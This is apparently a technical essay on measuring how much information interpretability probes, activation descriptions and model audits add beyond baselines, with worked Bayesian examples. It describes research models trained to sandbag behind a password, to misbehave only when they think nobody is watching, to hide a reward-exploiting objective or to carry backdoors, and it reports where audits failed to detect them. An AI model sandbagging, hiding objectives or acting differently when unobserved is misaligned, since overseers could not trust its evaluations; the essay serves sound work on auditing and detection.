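The results support Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1's lead on parts of speech comes partly from word identity. When the probe already has the word's identity from layer 0, layer 1's lead on the 17 tags falls from 0.04 to 0.02 bits.

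The remaining leads for parts of speech may be too small to interpret. A probe that receives both inputs can ignore the baseline, so conditional information should never be lower than the result of subtraction. For sentiment at layer 1, it is 0.01 bits lower, so rounding and estimation error can be as large as the lead on the fine-grained tags.

The choice matters more in RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above its word vectors. Subtraction makes information about parts of speech appear to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the part already available from the word vectors fades, while the rest persists into deeper layers. The two methods give the same pattern for named entities and sentiment.

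Conditional probing would also have helped avoid the negative gains that Pimentel and colleagues found, because a probe given both BERT and fastText vectors could have matched the fastText result without using BERT's, apart from any overfitting. The baseline could also be the score of a text monitor or a simpler probe instead of a word vector.

### Baselines that ignore the explanation

A test can also contain the answer by accident. Researchers use language models to explain what activates each feature of a sparse autoencoder, and then to score the explanations. In a test called *fuzzing*, the scorer receives an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and must decide whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The correct answer is yes if the feature was active in the passage.

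Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on the public site Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the passages with an active feature, the strongest activation fell on the ninth of 17 tokens, because the site had centered the passages on it. Chen tested a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the explanations.

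The exact figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from Neuronpedia's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on inactive passages fell at random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule avoids this problem by using only the number of marks, which averages 1.9 on active passages and 3.6 on inactive ones. It scored 0.969.

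This second result limits how much any explanation could add. If active and inactive passages count equally, the answer to each item has 1 bit of entropy. A rule that is wrong 3.1% of the time leaves at most 0.20 bits of that entropy, so even a perfect explanation could add no more than this for an observer who knows how the test was built.

The language models may not have used these shortcuts. The centre rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 of the items each scorer saw, and the scorers rarely followed it on those items. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting marks worked well, but that could have another cause. Either way, a rule that ignores the explanations scores higher than 0.838, so a score of 0.838 isn't evidence that the explanations are informative.

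Chen then removed the position shortcut by testing explanations on 64-token windows of ordinary web text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer predicted the feature's activation on every token, and its score was the correlation between its predictions and the true activations. The two scorers were Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options, and Llama 3.1 8B.

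| Predictor | Stored passages | Natural windows |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with the explanation | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the explanation | 0.386 | 0.194 |
| Rule that predicts activity on the centre token only | 0.72 | 0.003 |

Both models scored higher on the stored passages, but they beat the rule only on the natural windows. With shuffled explanations, their scores on the natural windows fell to 0.013 and 0.019, so the explanations accounted for nearly all of the performance there. The evidence is weaker for Llama, which did no better than an oracle that uses the true activations to pick the best fixed position for each feature.

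These shortcuts are a problem for the levels of the scores, especially when researchers compare scores across tests built differently. They don't necessarily make the published rankings of features wrong. Jev's rankings on the two sets of passages had a correlation of 0.73, and a preregistered test didn't show that the position shortcut had reordered the features.

Another of Chen's experiments shows why the baseline for a trained scorer should be the same scorer trained without explanations. A small network trained on the stored passages scored 0.526 on new features. The same network trained from the start without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. When the first network was instead given a blank explanation, it kept only 12% of its score. That drop suggests that it relied almost entirely on the explanation, but it is a worse measure of what explanations add because the network had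 never seen a blank one in training. Conditional probing trains a separate probe for the baseline for the same reason.

The choice of an "empty" explanation matters in the same way. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) measures the information that an explanation provides about the correct label, relative to random noise. ChatGPT was given the label before it wrote each explanation, so a text that merely repeated the label would receive full credit. Zhu and Rudzicz note that an earlier method, REV, uses vacuous explanations as its baseline instead. That baseline is better for testing whether the reasons add anything to the label.

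### What descriptions of activations add to the text

Several recent tools use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Such a description may be accurate and detailed but contain only information the observer could have got from the prompt.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has two parts, a verbalizer that describes an activation vector and a reconstructor that tries to recover the vector from the description. Its usual score is the share of variance explained:

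$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average vector. The baseline is therefore a system that always outputs the average. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for NLAs on Anthropic's Claude models. They argue that these scores show only that a description identifies the activation, and that a false description could do this too. A verbalizer could also score well by repeating the prompt word for word, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out. Its output would beat the average vector easily but tell an observer who has the prompt nothing new.

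*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding baseline. A judge model answers a question about the source text from the description alone. The paper compares the probability the judge gives the correct answer with the probability it gives that answer after reading the description of a closely related text that has a different answer. The average log ratio rose from 0.6–1.1 nats (0.9–1.6 bits) to 1.2–2.4 nats (1.7–3.5 bits) early in training, so the descriptions contain more than the general topic. Yet the source text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims in descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released.

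These log ratios aren't amounts of mutual information. Suppose a judge gives each answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5. The right description raises the correct answer's probability to 0.8, and the wrong one lowers it to 0.2. The log ratio is then 2 bits, although the question has only 1 bit of entropy. The right description provided 0.68 bits, and the other 1.32 came from the wrong description misleading the judge. Because the judge never sees the source text, the test measures what the description preserves from the text and can't show whether the description adds anything to it.

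To test whether a description of a model's activations adds information beyond the prompt, researchers need a baseline that reads the prompt itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two methods on factual questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the describing model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without further training. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 0.64 with Latent Interpretation Tuning and 0.38 with Patchscopes. The same model also scored 0.64 when given only the prompt and the question.

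Two approaches with equal scores could be right about different questions, as in the middle row of the first table, so equal scores don't prove that the descriptions add nothing. But Li and colleagues found further evidence that the describing model relies on the prompt and its own knowledge. They trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate as the first method's on most tasks.

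They also trained target models on invented biographies, so that the facts were in the target but not in the describing model. When both the people and their attributes were made up, both methods scored zero on all six attributes. When the names were realistic but the attributes were shuffled, the describing model's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. These failures show that the describing model couldn't extract the facts, but they don't show that the activations lacked them.

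A cleaner design keeps the text constant. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. In one test, models with different secret words all process the same request for a hint and the same neutral reply. The text provides no information about which word a model has, so any information the oracle provides about the word must come from the activations. The two identical denials in *Telling FIBS* work the same way.

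When the text can't be kept constant, researchers can ask questions that are hard to answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. An oracle given only the last token's activations scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10, higher than Qwen3-8B scored on the same question with the full text. A comparison can therefore also be unfair to the activations if the text reader gets the whole passage but the oracle gets only one token's activations.

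The largest of these tests, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit. It collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

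They turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change a behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to a tool. The tools were activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders. This design measures conditional information directly, because Claude has the transcript in both conditions.

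On 1,294 claims about Gemma, none of the tools improved on the transcript alone. The change in AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across all the settings tested, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tool outputs changed the predictions, but the misleading outputs offset the helpful ones. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they included the causal link between them for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

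Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with audits of models trained to have a hidden behaviour, where the same kinds of tool have helped. In those audits, a description can reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas in ordinary conversations the cause is usually in the prompt already and the hard part is working out which feature of it matters. Their null result therefore provides little evidence about hidden objectives. They also excluded tools that intervene on the model, since an intervention could come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict.

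The result also depends on who reads the text. An ideal reader who knew the model's weights could compute the activations from the prompt, so a description of them would add nothing. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost all of 32 phrasings, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. A reader with both could ignore the text, so the descriptions must add something for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, which leaves less for the descriptions to add. Karvonen and colleagues used only predictors far stronger than the models they studied, so a weaker reader might have benefited from the tools.

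### Setting and reporting the baseline

The following procedure works for both probes and explanations.

1. List what the person who will use the result already has, such as the base rate, the prompt, the response and the output of any existing monitor. Use all of it as the baseline.
2. Give the baseline the strongest reader that this person could use, with as much training data and tuning as the new method receives.
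3. Score the baseline alone, then the baseline together with the new signal, on the same cases. If the reader needs training, train it separately for each condition. Report both scores and a confidence interval for the difference.
4. Look for shortcuts in the test. Try rules that use only the position, length, order or number of marks of the items, and replace each explanation with one that belongs to another item. Choose the rules before seeing the results, because the best of many rules chosen afterwards will look too strong.
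5. State the baseline and its reader next to the number, as in "0.18 bits about deception beyond the flag of a text monitor that is right 80% of the time".

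## Measuring the information in an audit of a whole model

A researcher can test a probe on thousands of labelled responses, but testing an audit requires labelled models, and somebody has to train each one. The formulas for a probe's flag still apply, with a model in place of a response, but the counts are much smaller and the error rates are harder to apply to a new case.

### The procedure

Call a model *affected* if it has the trait that the audit is looking for, and *clean* if it doesn't.

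1. State the trait precisely enough that two people who knew everything about a model would agree on whether it is affected. "Trained on toxic comments" passes this test and "misaligned" doesn't.
2. List the actions open to whoever will use the result, and what each action costs for an affected model and for a clean one. With two actions, such as releasing a model or holding it back, the costs set a decision threshold. If releasing an affected model is $c$ times as bad as holding back a clean one, the threshold is $1/(1+c)$.
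3. Set a prior for the trait. Nobody knows what share of new language models have a hidden objective, so it is best to repeat the calculation for several priors.
4. Fix the tools, the time limit, the auditor's instructions and the rule for flagging a model.
5. Run the audit on affected models and on clean models made in the same way. The auditor shouldn't know which is which, or how many there are of each. The *hit rate* $t$ is the share of affected models that the audit flags, and the *false-alarm rate* $f$ is the share of clean ones.
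6. Compute the posterior for each result, and from the posteriors compute each measure.
7. Give an interval for every figure.

The fourth step is easy to neglect. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate apply only to the exact version of the audit that produced them. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to test another and judge models score the result from 1 to 10. They varied only the background material given to the auditing model. For reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks, adding an unrelated codebase lowered one average score from 4.8 to 1.3. Adding transcripts of the target model's behaviour on a related benchmark raised another from 1.7 to 6.1, and adding the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase. If a developer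 flags every model that scores above 5, the same model could pass or fail depending on which documents the auditing model was given.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit flags 8 of 10 affected models and 1 of 10 clean ones, so that $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$. Releasing an affected model is again ten times as bad as holding back a clean one, which puts the threshold at 1 in 11. The table treats the two rates as exact.

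| Quantity | Even prior: before → after | Reduction | 5% prior: before → after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the trait, model flagged | 50% → 89% | | 5% → 30% | |
| Probability of the trait, model not flagged | 50% → 18% | | 5% → 1.2% | |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 → 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.286 → 0.197 | 0.09 |
| Brier (one-term) | 0.25 → 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.0475 → 0.0380 | 0.0095 |
| Zero-one error | 0.50 → 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0 |
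| Expected cost | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 → 0.195 | 0.305 |

As with a probe's flag, the most likely answer can differ from the decision with the lowest expected loss. At the 5% prior, a flagged model is probably clean, but its 30% chance of being affected is well above the threshold for holding it back. At a 50% prior, the developer would hold back every model with or without the audit, since even an unflagged one has an 18% chance of being affected.

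The reductions are averages over both results. At the 5% prior, the divergence from prior to posterior is 0.46 bits if the audit flags the model and 0.03 bits if it doesn't.

### Intervals for a small number of models

Ten models of each kind give only rough estimates of the two rates. The standard exact 95% interval (Clopper-Pearson) runs from 44% to 97% for the hit rate and from 0.3% to 45% for the false-alarm rate.

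To get an interval for the information itself, we can take every pair of rates that makes the observed counts at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting pair does, and find the smallest and largest information among them. This gives a roughly 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.07 to 0.76 bits at an even prior and from 0.01 to 0.21 bits at a 5% prior. The audit almost certainly provides some information, but we can't tell from the data whether it is weak or excellent.

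The estimate also tends to be too high. An audit that flagged models by coin toss would provide no information, but testing it on ten models of each kind would give an estimate of about 0.04 bits on average at an even prior.

A developer usually wants the posterior for one new model, and calculating it directly from the observed rates gives too confident an answer. If every possible rate seemed equally plausible before the test, applying Bayes' rule amounts to adding one imaginary flagged model and one imaginary unflagged model to each group. The rates then become 9/12 and 2/12, and with a 5% prior, a flag raises the probability of the trait to 19% instead of 30%.

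This correction matters most when a test produces no false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Taken at face value, these counts imply that a flagged model is certain to have a backdoor, whatever the prior. A single false alarm would then receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. But zero out of 13 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 25%. At a 5% prior, the probability of a backdoor after a flag could be as low as 16%, even if the hit rate is exactly as observed. Adding the imaginary models to the counts gives a probability of 40%.

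When the prior probability of a backdoor is low, the test most needs more clean models. If the scanner had flagged none of 120 clean models, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be 3%, and a flag would mean at least a 60% chance of a backdoor. Testing this many models is feasible when they take little compute to train. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests a backdoor detector for image generators on 120 benign models per applicable attack setting. These are small add-ons to a larger model, trained with the same configurations as the poisoned ones but without the backdoor objective. The configurations need to match because the detector's raw scores rise with the size of the training set, and one type of poisoned model used far more training data than ordinary benign ones. Otherwise, the detector could identify those poisoned models by the amount of training data instead of the backdoor.

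Models trained in similar ways also provide less evidence than the same number of models trained in different ways. AuditBench's 56 models share one base model and cover only 14 behaviours and four training methods. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour with either synthetic documents or chat transcripts, then trained the model in one of two ways to resist confessing. Averaged over tools, their agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents and, by subtraction, in about 31% on those trained on transcripts. An auditor who applies that tool's overall rate of 58% to a new model assumes that the model's trait arose from the same mixture of methods.

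### Why affected models alone are not enough

An auditor who reports a hidden objective in every model has a hit rate of 100% and provides no information. Bayes' rule makes the reason plain:

$$\frac{P(\text{affected} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

where $\pi$ is the prior. A test on affected models alone estimates $t$ and leaves $f$ unknown. Without $f$ there is no posterior, and entropy, Brier score, accuracy and cost after the audit are all computed from posteriors.

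Marks and colleagues' 2025 auditing game included no benign models, so it did not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Its model had a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how its behaviour was rewarded, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams detected it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this game with its own, which did include benign models. Even if we treat three out of four as an exact hit rate, the information at an even prior could be anything from 0 bits, if the teams would have raised the same alarm about 75% of benign models, to 0.55 bits, if they would never have done so. The four teams also examined the same model, so there is only one affected case.

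Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* that the false-alarm rate can be high. They trained five models to misbehave only when the instructions suggested that nobody would review the response. For example, one model ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. Each model had a matched control without the hidden behaviour. They tried ten standard attacks for drawing out hidden behaviour, such as writing the first words of the response for the model. With 100 responses per attack and model, every attack produced the behaviour at indistinguishable rates in affected models and controls. An auditor who saw only the affected models would have counted these responses as successful detections. With the controls included, $t$ and $f$ are about equal, so the attacks provide close to zero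 bits.

AuditBench's success rates come only from models with a hidden behaviour, so they can't show how much its audits reveal about whether a model has one. They could help measure how much an audit reveals about which behaviour a model has. If an auditor already knows that a model has one of the 14 behaviours, all equally likely, the entropy is 3.81 bits, and every model in the benchmark is a valid test case. To calculate the information, a researcher would need to know how often each behaviour leads to each set of guesses, including the wrong ones.

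The published success rate depends on what the auditor knows beforehand, so it can't substitute for a measure of the information gained. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours and picked ten at random, without looking at the model, would succeed 71% of the time. With the best tool, the agent succeeded 58% of the time, but it had to find the behaviour among an open-ended range of possibilities, which is much harder.

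### Audits that include clean models

Taylor and colleagues' game shows how badly auditors can do when some of the models are clean. A red team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, which means concealing a capability during an evaluation, and underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give models distracting habits such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the task and were not allowed to train the models. They flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three benign ones.

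With $t = 1/2$ and $f = 1$, the estimated information at an even prior is 0.31 bits, which is a good score for this failure, because the only unflagged model was a sandbagger. An observer who knew that these auditors' flags ran backwards could learn from them. But five models are far too few to establish that pattern, and Taylor and colleagues say that even the ten models from their trial and final games can't support quantitative detection metrics.

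In a test this small, it is better to score the auditors' own probabilities. If the auditors had given 90% for each model they flagged and 10% for the one they didn't, their average Brier score would have been 0.65, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving 50% every time. A score based on the auditors' actual probabilities includes calibration loss, which mutual information leaves out. Taylor and colleagues collected probabilities for each model and task, so their design allows this calculation.

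Kane and colleagues propose an audit that performed better on their matched pairs. They fine-tune a small, randomly chosen fraction of a model's parameters on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and measure how far the model adopts it. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the affected model scored higher than its control in all five pairs. The exact confidence interval for that success rate is 48% to 100%, which just includes the 50% expected from guessing.

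They also tested the method on seven versions of AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, chosen beforehand because they clearly showed their stated behaviour. The method distinguished all seven from plain Qwen3-14B. But plain Qwen3-14B was the only control, so the comparison can't provide a false-alarm rate for clean models in general. To choose a threshold for a new model, an auditor would need to know how much clean models vary.

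The largest tests come from research on backdoors, also called Trojans. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, supplied researchers with labelled sets of clean and poisoned networks and evaluated their detectors on other sets. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), Huster, Lin and colleagues used rounds with 120 to 288 training models. They follow TrojAI's convention of reporting cross-entropy as well as AUC, and note that cross-entropy reflects both accuracy and calibration.

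When the test includes both clean and poisoned models, a detector's cross-entropy converts directly to bits of information, as a probe's does. If half the test models are poisoned, a detector with a cross-entropy of 0.43 bits provides at least 0.57 bits about whether a model is poisoned, ignoring sampling error. In one of the paper's simpler experiments, the average size of a network's weights couldn't separate clean from poisoned image classifiers at all. A classifier that used the size of each layer's weights separately correctly classified 64% of unseen models. If half of them were poisoned and both types of error were equally common, its classifications provided only 0.06 bits.

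| Test | Affected models | Clean models | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues' game | 1 | 0 | A success rate among teams |
| AuditBench success rates | 56 | 0 | Information about which behaviour, given the guesses |
| Sandbagging game, first phase | 2 | 3 | A score for the auditors' probabilities |
| Matched pairs of Kane and colleagues | 5 | 5 | Every measure, with very wide intervals |
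| Microsoft's backdoor scanner | 41 | 13 | Every measure, with a poorly known false-alarm rate |
| TrojAI detection rounds | Dozens or more | Dozens or more | Every measure |

TrojAI's detection rounds produced the best statistics, but mostly for networks much smaller than current language models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as an unsolved problem because the number of possible inputs makes the older detection methods infeasible. It also reports that networks can develop "natural" Trojans from accidental patterns in their training data. If a detector flags one of these in a clean network, the official labels count it as a false alarm, although the detector may have found a real weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues warn of a similar problem, since their models inherited quirks from the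 base model that an agent might reasonably report. The precise definition of the trait required in the first step determines which of these findings count.

### Value of information in the toxic-comments audit

The toxic-comments audit by Guo and colleagues specifies a decision more fully than the others do. The state is which of the two models processed a comment, the actions are to flag that model or not, and the payoff is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Comments are randomly assigned to the models, so the prior is about even.

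They measure a signal $V$ by its *value of information*, the gain in expected payoff for an ideal Bayesian reasoner who knows how signals and states are related:

$$\Delta_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid v\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\big]$$

Here $u(a,s)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in state $s$. If the payoff is accuracy, $\Delta_V$ is the expected reduction in zero-one error. Guo and colleagues also show how to repeat the analysis over many payoff functions.

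The explanations come from a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a model's activations from a list of 8,192 numbers, or *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Qwen3-14B, a language model, wrote a short description of each feature from text that activated it. The observer saw the input comment, the model's continuation and the descriptions of the one to five most important features.

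### What the clustering does

A direct estimate of $\Delta_V$ would be useless for signals like these because almost every comment occurs only once. A reasoner could match each comment to the model that happened to process it and appear to be right every time. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar signals into clusters.

The algorithm splits the data into a training part and a test part. It clusters the explanations, then clusters the input texts within each combination of explanation cluster and model output. It uses the training part to estimate how often each text cluster belongs to each model, and checks the resulting decisions on the test part. It repeats this with different numbers of clusters, rejects any version that does noticeably better on the training part than on the test part, and keeps the version with the best overall performance.

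Every text cluster lies inside a single explanation cluster, so anyone who knows the text cluster also knows the explanation cluster. The estimate therefore always makes texts worth at least as much as explanations. Guo and colleagues do this deliberately because their theory requires that ordering, but the results therefore can't test the theory.

In this audit, the nesting also hides where the information comes from. The experimenters assigned comments to models at random, so a comment by itself contains no information about which model processed it. Apart from sampling error, the text clusters can predict the model only through the continuations and explanations in which the algorithm nested them.

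This changes the meaning of one of the main results. The value of the explanations rises as the number of features goes from one to three, then levels off about 4% below the benchmark, which is the value of the text clusters. Guo and colleagues conclude that the features alone provide enough information for the decision. That is plausible for these two models, but the small gap doesn't show that three features capture nearly everything in the text, because the text had no information of its own to capture.

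The levelling-off may mean that the fourth and fifth features add nothing, or that the clusters are too coarse to capture what these features add, because the algorithm considered at most 100 clusters. The five features include the first three, so the true value for all five can't be lower than the true value for those three.

### Proposition 1 and the ideal reasoner

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the output. With $R$ for the reasoner's expected payoff, $X$ for the input, $\hat{Y}$ for the output and $Z$ for the explanation,

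$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The proof assumes that the explanation is a function of the input and output. Once those are fixed, the explanation is fixed too, whatever the state of the world:

$$P(z \mid x, \hat{y}, s) = P(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

The assumption is reasonable for the cases that motivated the framework. When a doctor uses a known model to diagnose a patient, the state is whether the patient is ill. A chart of which symptoms influenced the model's prediction is calculated from the symptoms and the model, so it can help the doctor interpret the symptoms but adds no new evidence about the illness.

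In an audit, the state is a fact about the model. The features are calculated from the model's activations, which depend on both the input and the model that processed it. Two models can receive the same comment and write the same continuation but have different active features. The condition in the proof then fails, as it does for the two identical denials in *Telling FIBS*. If a feature is active on 80% of comments in the first model and 10% in the second, it provides 0.40 bits per comment, as in the worked example, even when the comment and continuation provide none.

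How much information the activations add depends on what else the observer has. An ideal reasoner who knew both models from Guo and colleagues could calculate how likely each was to write a given continuation, and a long continuation might be enough to show which model wrote it without any features. When the continuations are short or identical, the activations could provide most of the information.

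Hullman applies the proposition to the same audit in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. She argues that the upper limit on performance depends on the task, not the interpretability method, because an explanation can only help someone extract what is already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. For an audit, the limit has to account for whatever part of the model the method reads, so a tool that reads activations can raise the limit for an auditor who could otherwise only chat with the model.

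A corrected version of the proposition holds for audits as well. By the data-processing inequality, the explanation adds no information if the reasoner also has the activations from which the tool calculated it. But developers can't read billions of numbers, so descriptions may still help them a great deal. In an earlier post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman also distinguishes explanations that provide information about the state from those that help an imperfect reader use information already available.

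### Information available and information used

An ideal reasoner's gain shows what information is available. To find out how much of it an auditor uses, Guo and colleagues measure an explanation's *behavioural value*, which is the auditor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Their auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which answered yes or no for each comment.

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
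|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The gain keeps rising after the available value levels off. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the auditor extracts too little from the features, and they suggest training the auditor to fix this. Extra features might repeat the same evidence in a form that Qwen can recognise more easily.

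Some of the shortfall may come from the instructions. Hullman writes that researchers must at least tell participants the possible actions and states, the scoring rule and the prior. The simulated auditor's prompt included neither the prior nor the scoring rule. The auditor also had to say whether the model was "toxic/harmful", while the correct answer depended on whether its training data were toxic. A model trained on toxic comments may write a harmless continuation, and an auditor who answers the question as asked will then be marked wrong.

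The comparison between seeing features and seeing none has another weakness. Only the prompt with features starts by casting Qwen as a security analyst. This difference can't explain the increase from one feature to five, but it could shift all five gains up or down. A better control would keep the wording and replace the features with those of another comment.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment with real people shows why such a control matters. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's prediction raised their accuracy by 0.10. Highlighting random words raised it by 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.10. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so most of the improvement could have come from something else, such as closer attention to the task. A behavioural gain alone is therefore weak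 evidence that an auditor used the information in an explanation.

The toxic-comments audit is also limited by its two models and its simulated auditor. Qwen's gain of 0.04 is an estimate for one language model with one prompt, and people might use the same descriptions better or worse than Qwen did. Qwen also wrote the descriptions, so it may have understood them unusually well or repeated its own mistakes.

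AuditBench provides evidence about the same gap from a wider range of models. An ideal auditor never does worse with an additional tool, because they can ignore it, but Sheshadri and colleagues' agent often did worse. Its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% when it used a tool that adjusts the model's activations to make it more honest. The adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false confessions. Another tool let the agent have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, but the agent never used it in two-thirds of runs. A sparse autoencoder did help in one set of runs, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent's successes rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 after the tool showed it features related to AI governance.

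Sheshadri and colleagues tried to separate the available evidence from the agent's use of it. In one test, they gave a tool's entire output to a language model in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses, so the result didn't depend on the agent's choices about what to investigate. In another, they told a judge model the true behaviour and asked whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. The judge doesn't have to think of the right hypothesis, but the test doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. If the model cheats on programming tests, a judge who knows this may see features related to competitive programming as strong evidence, but a judge told instead that the model writes faulty reward functions may find the same features equally convincing. To measure the information in the output, researchers would also need to ask the judge about behaviours that the model doesn't have.

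## When the choice of measure changes the conclusion

Suppose a developer can run only one of two audits and thinks a model is as likely to be affected as clean. Audit A shows for certain which it is 30% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. Audit B always gives a verdict, which is right 80% of the time for affected and clean models alike. In the last row of the table, holding back a clean model counts as a loss of 1 and releasing an affected model as a loss of 19.

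| Measure | Audit A | Audit B | Better audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.300 | 0.278 | A |
| Brier reduction (one-term) | 0.075 | 0.090 | B |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.15 | 0.30 | B |
| Cost saved | 0.15 | 0 | A |

B saves nothing because it never changes the decision. With these costs, the developer should hold back any model with more than a 5% chance of being affected, and a model that passes B still has a 20% chance. A proves that 15% of models are clean, so the developer can release them.

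### Every proper score averages over decisions

Suppose a developer holds a model back when the probability that it is affected is above a threshold $r$. If the loss from releasing an affected model is $2(1-r)$ and the loss from holding back a clean one is $2r$, then $r$ is the best threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the ratio of the first loss to the second is 19 to 1.

Let $L_r(q,x)$ be the loss of a developer who acts on the forecast $q$ when the truth is $x$. Schervish showed that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no target is a weighted sum of these losses:

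$$S(q,x) = \int_0^1 L_r(q,x)\,w(r)\,dr$$

The scale comes from *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023). On this scale, the Brier score weights all values of $r$ equally, with $w(r)=1$, and the logarithmic score gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, with $w(r) = 1/(2\ln 2 \cdot r(1-r))$ in bits.

Now let $V(r)$ be the expected loss without an audit minus the expected loss with it. The expected inaccuracy reduction under any proper score is then a weighted area under this one curve:

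$$R_S = \int_0^1 V(r)\,w(r)\,dr$$

At an even prior, $V(r)$ is $0.3\min(r,1-r)$ for audit A. For audit B, it is $\min(r,1-r)-0.2$ when the threshold $r$ is between 20% and 80%, and zero otherwise. The table gives some values of $V(r)$, and both curves are symmetric around 50%.

| Threshold | Cost ratio | Audit A | Audit B | Perfect audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.05 |
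| 20% | 4 to 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 28.6% | 2.5 to 1 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.286 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

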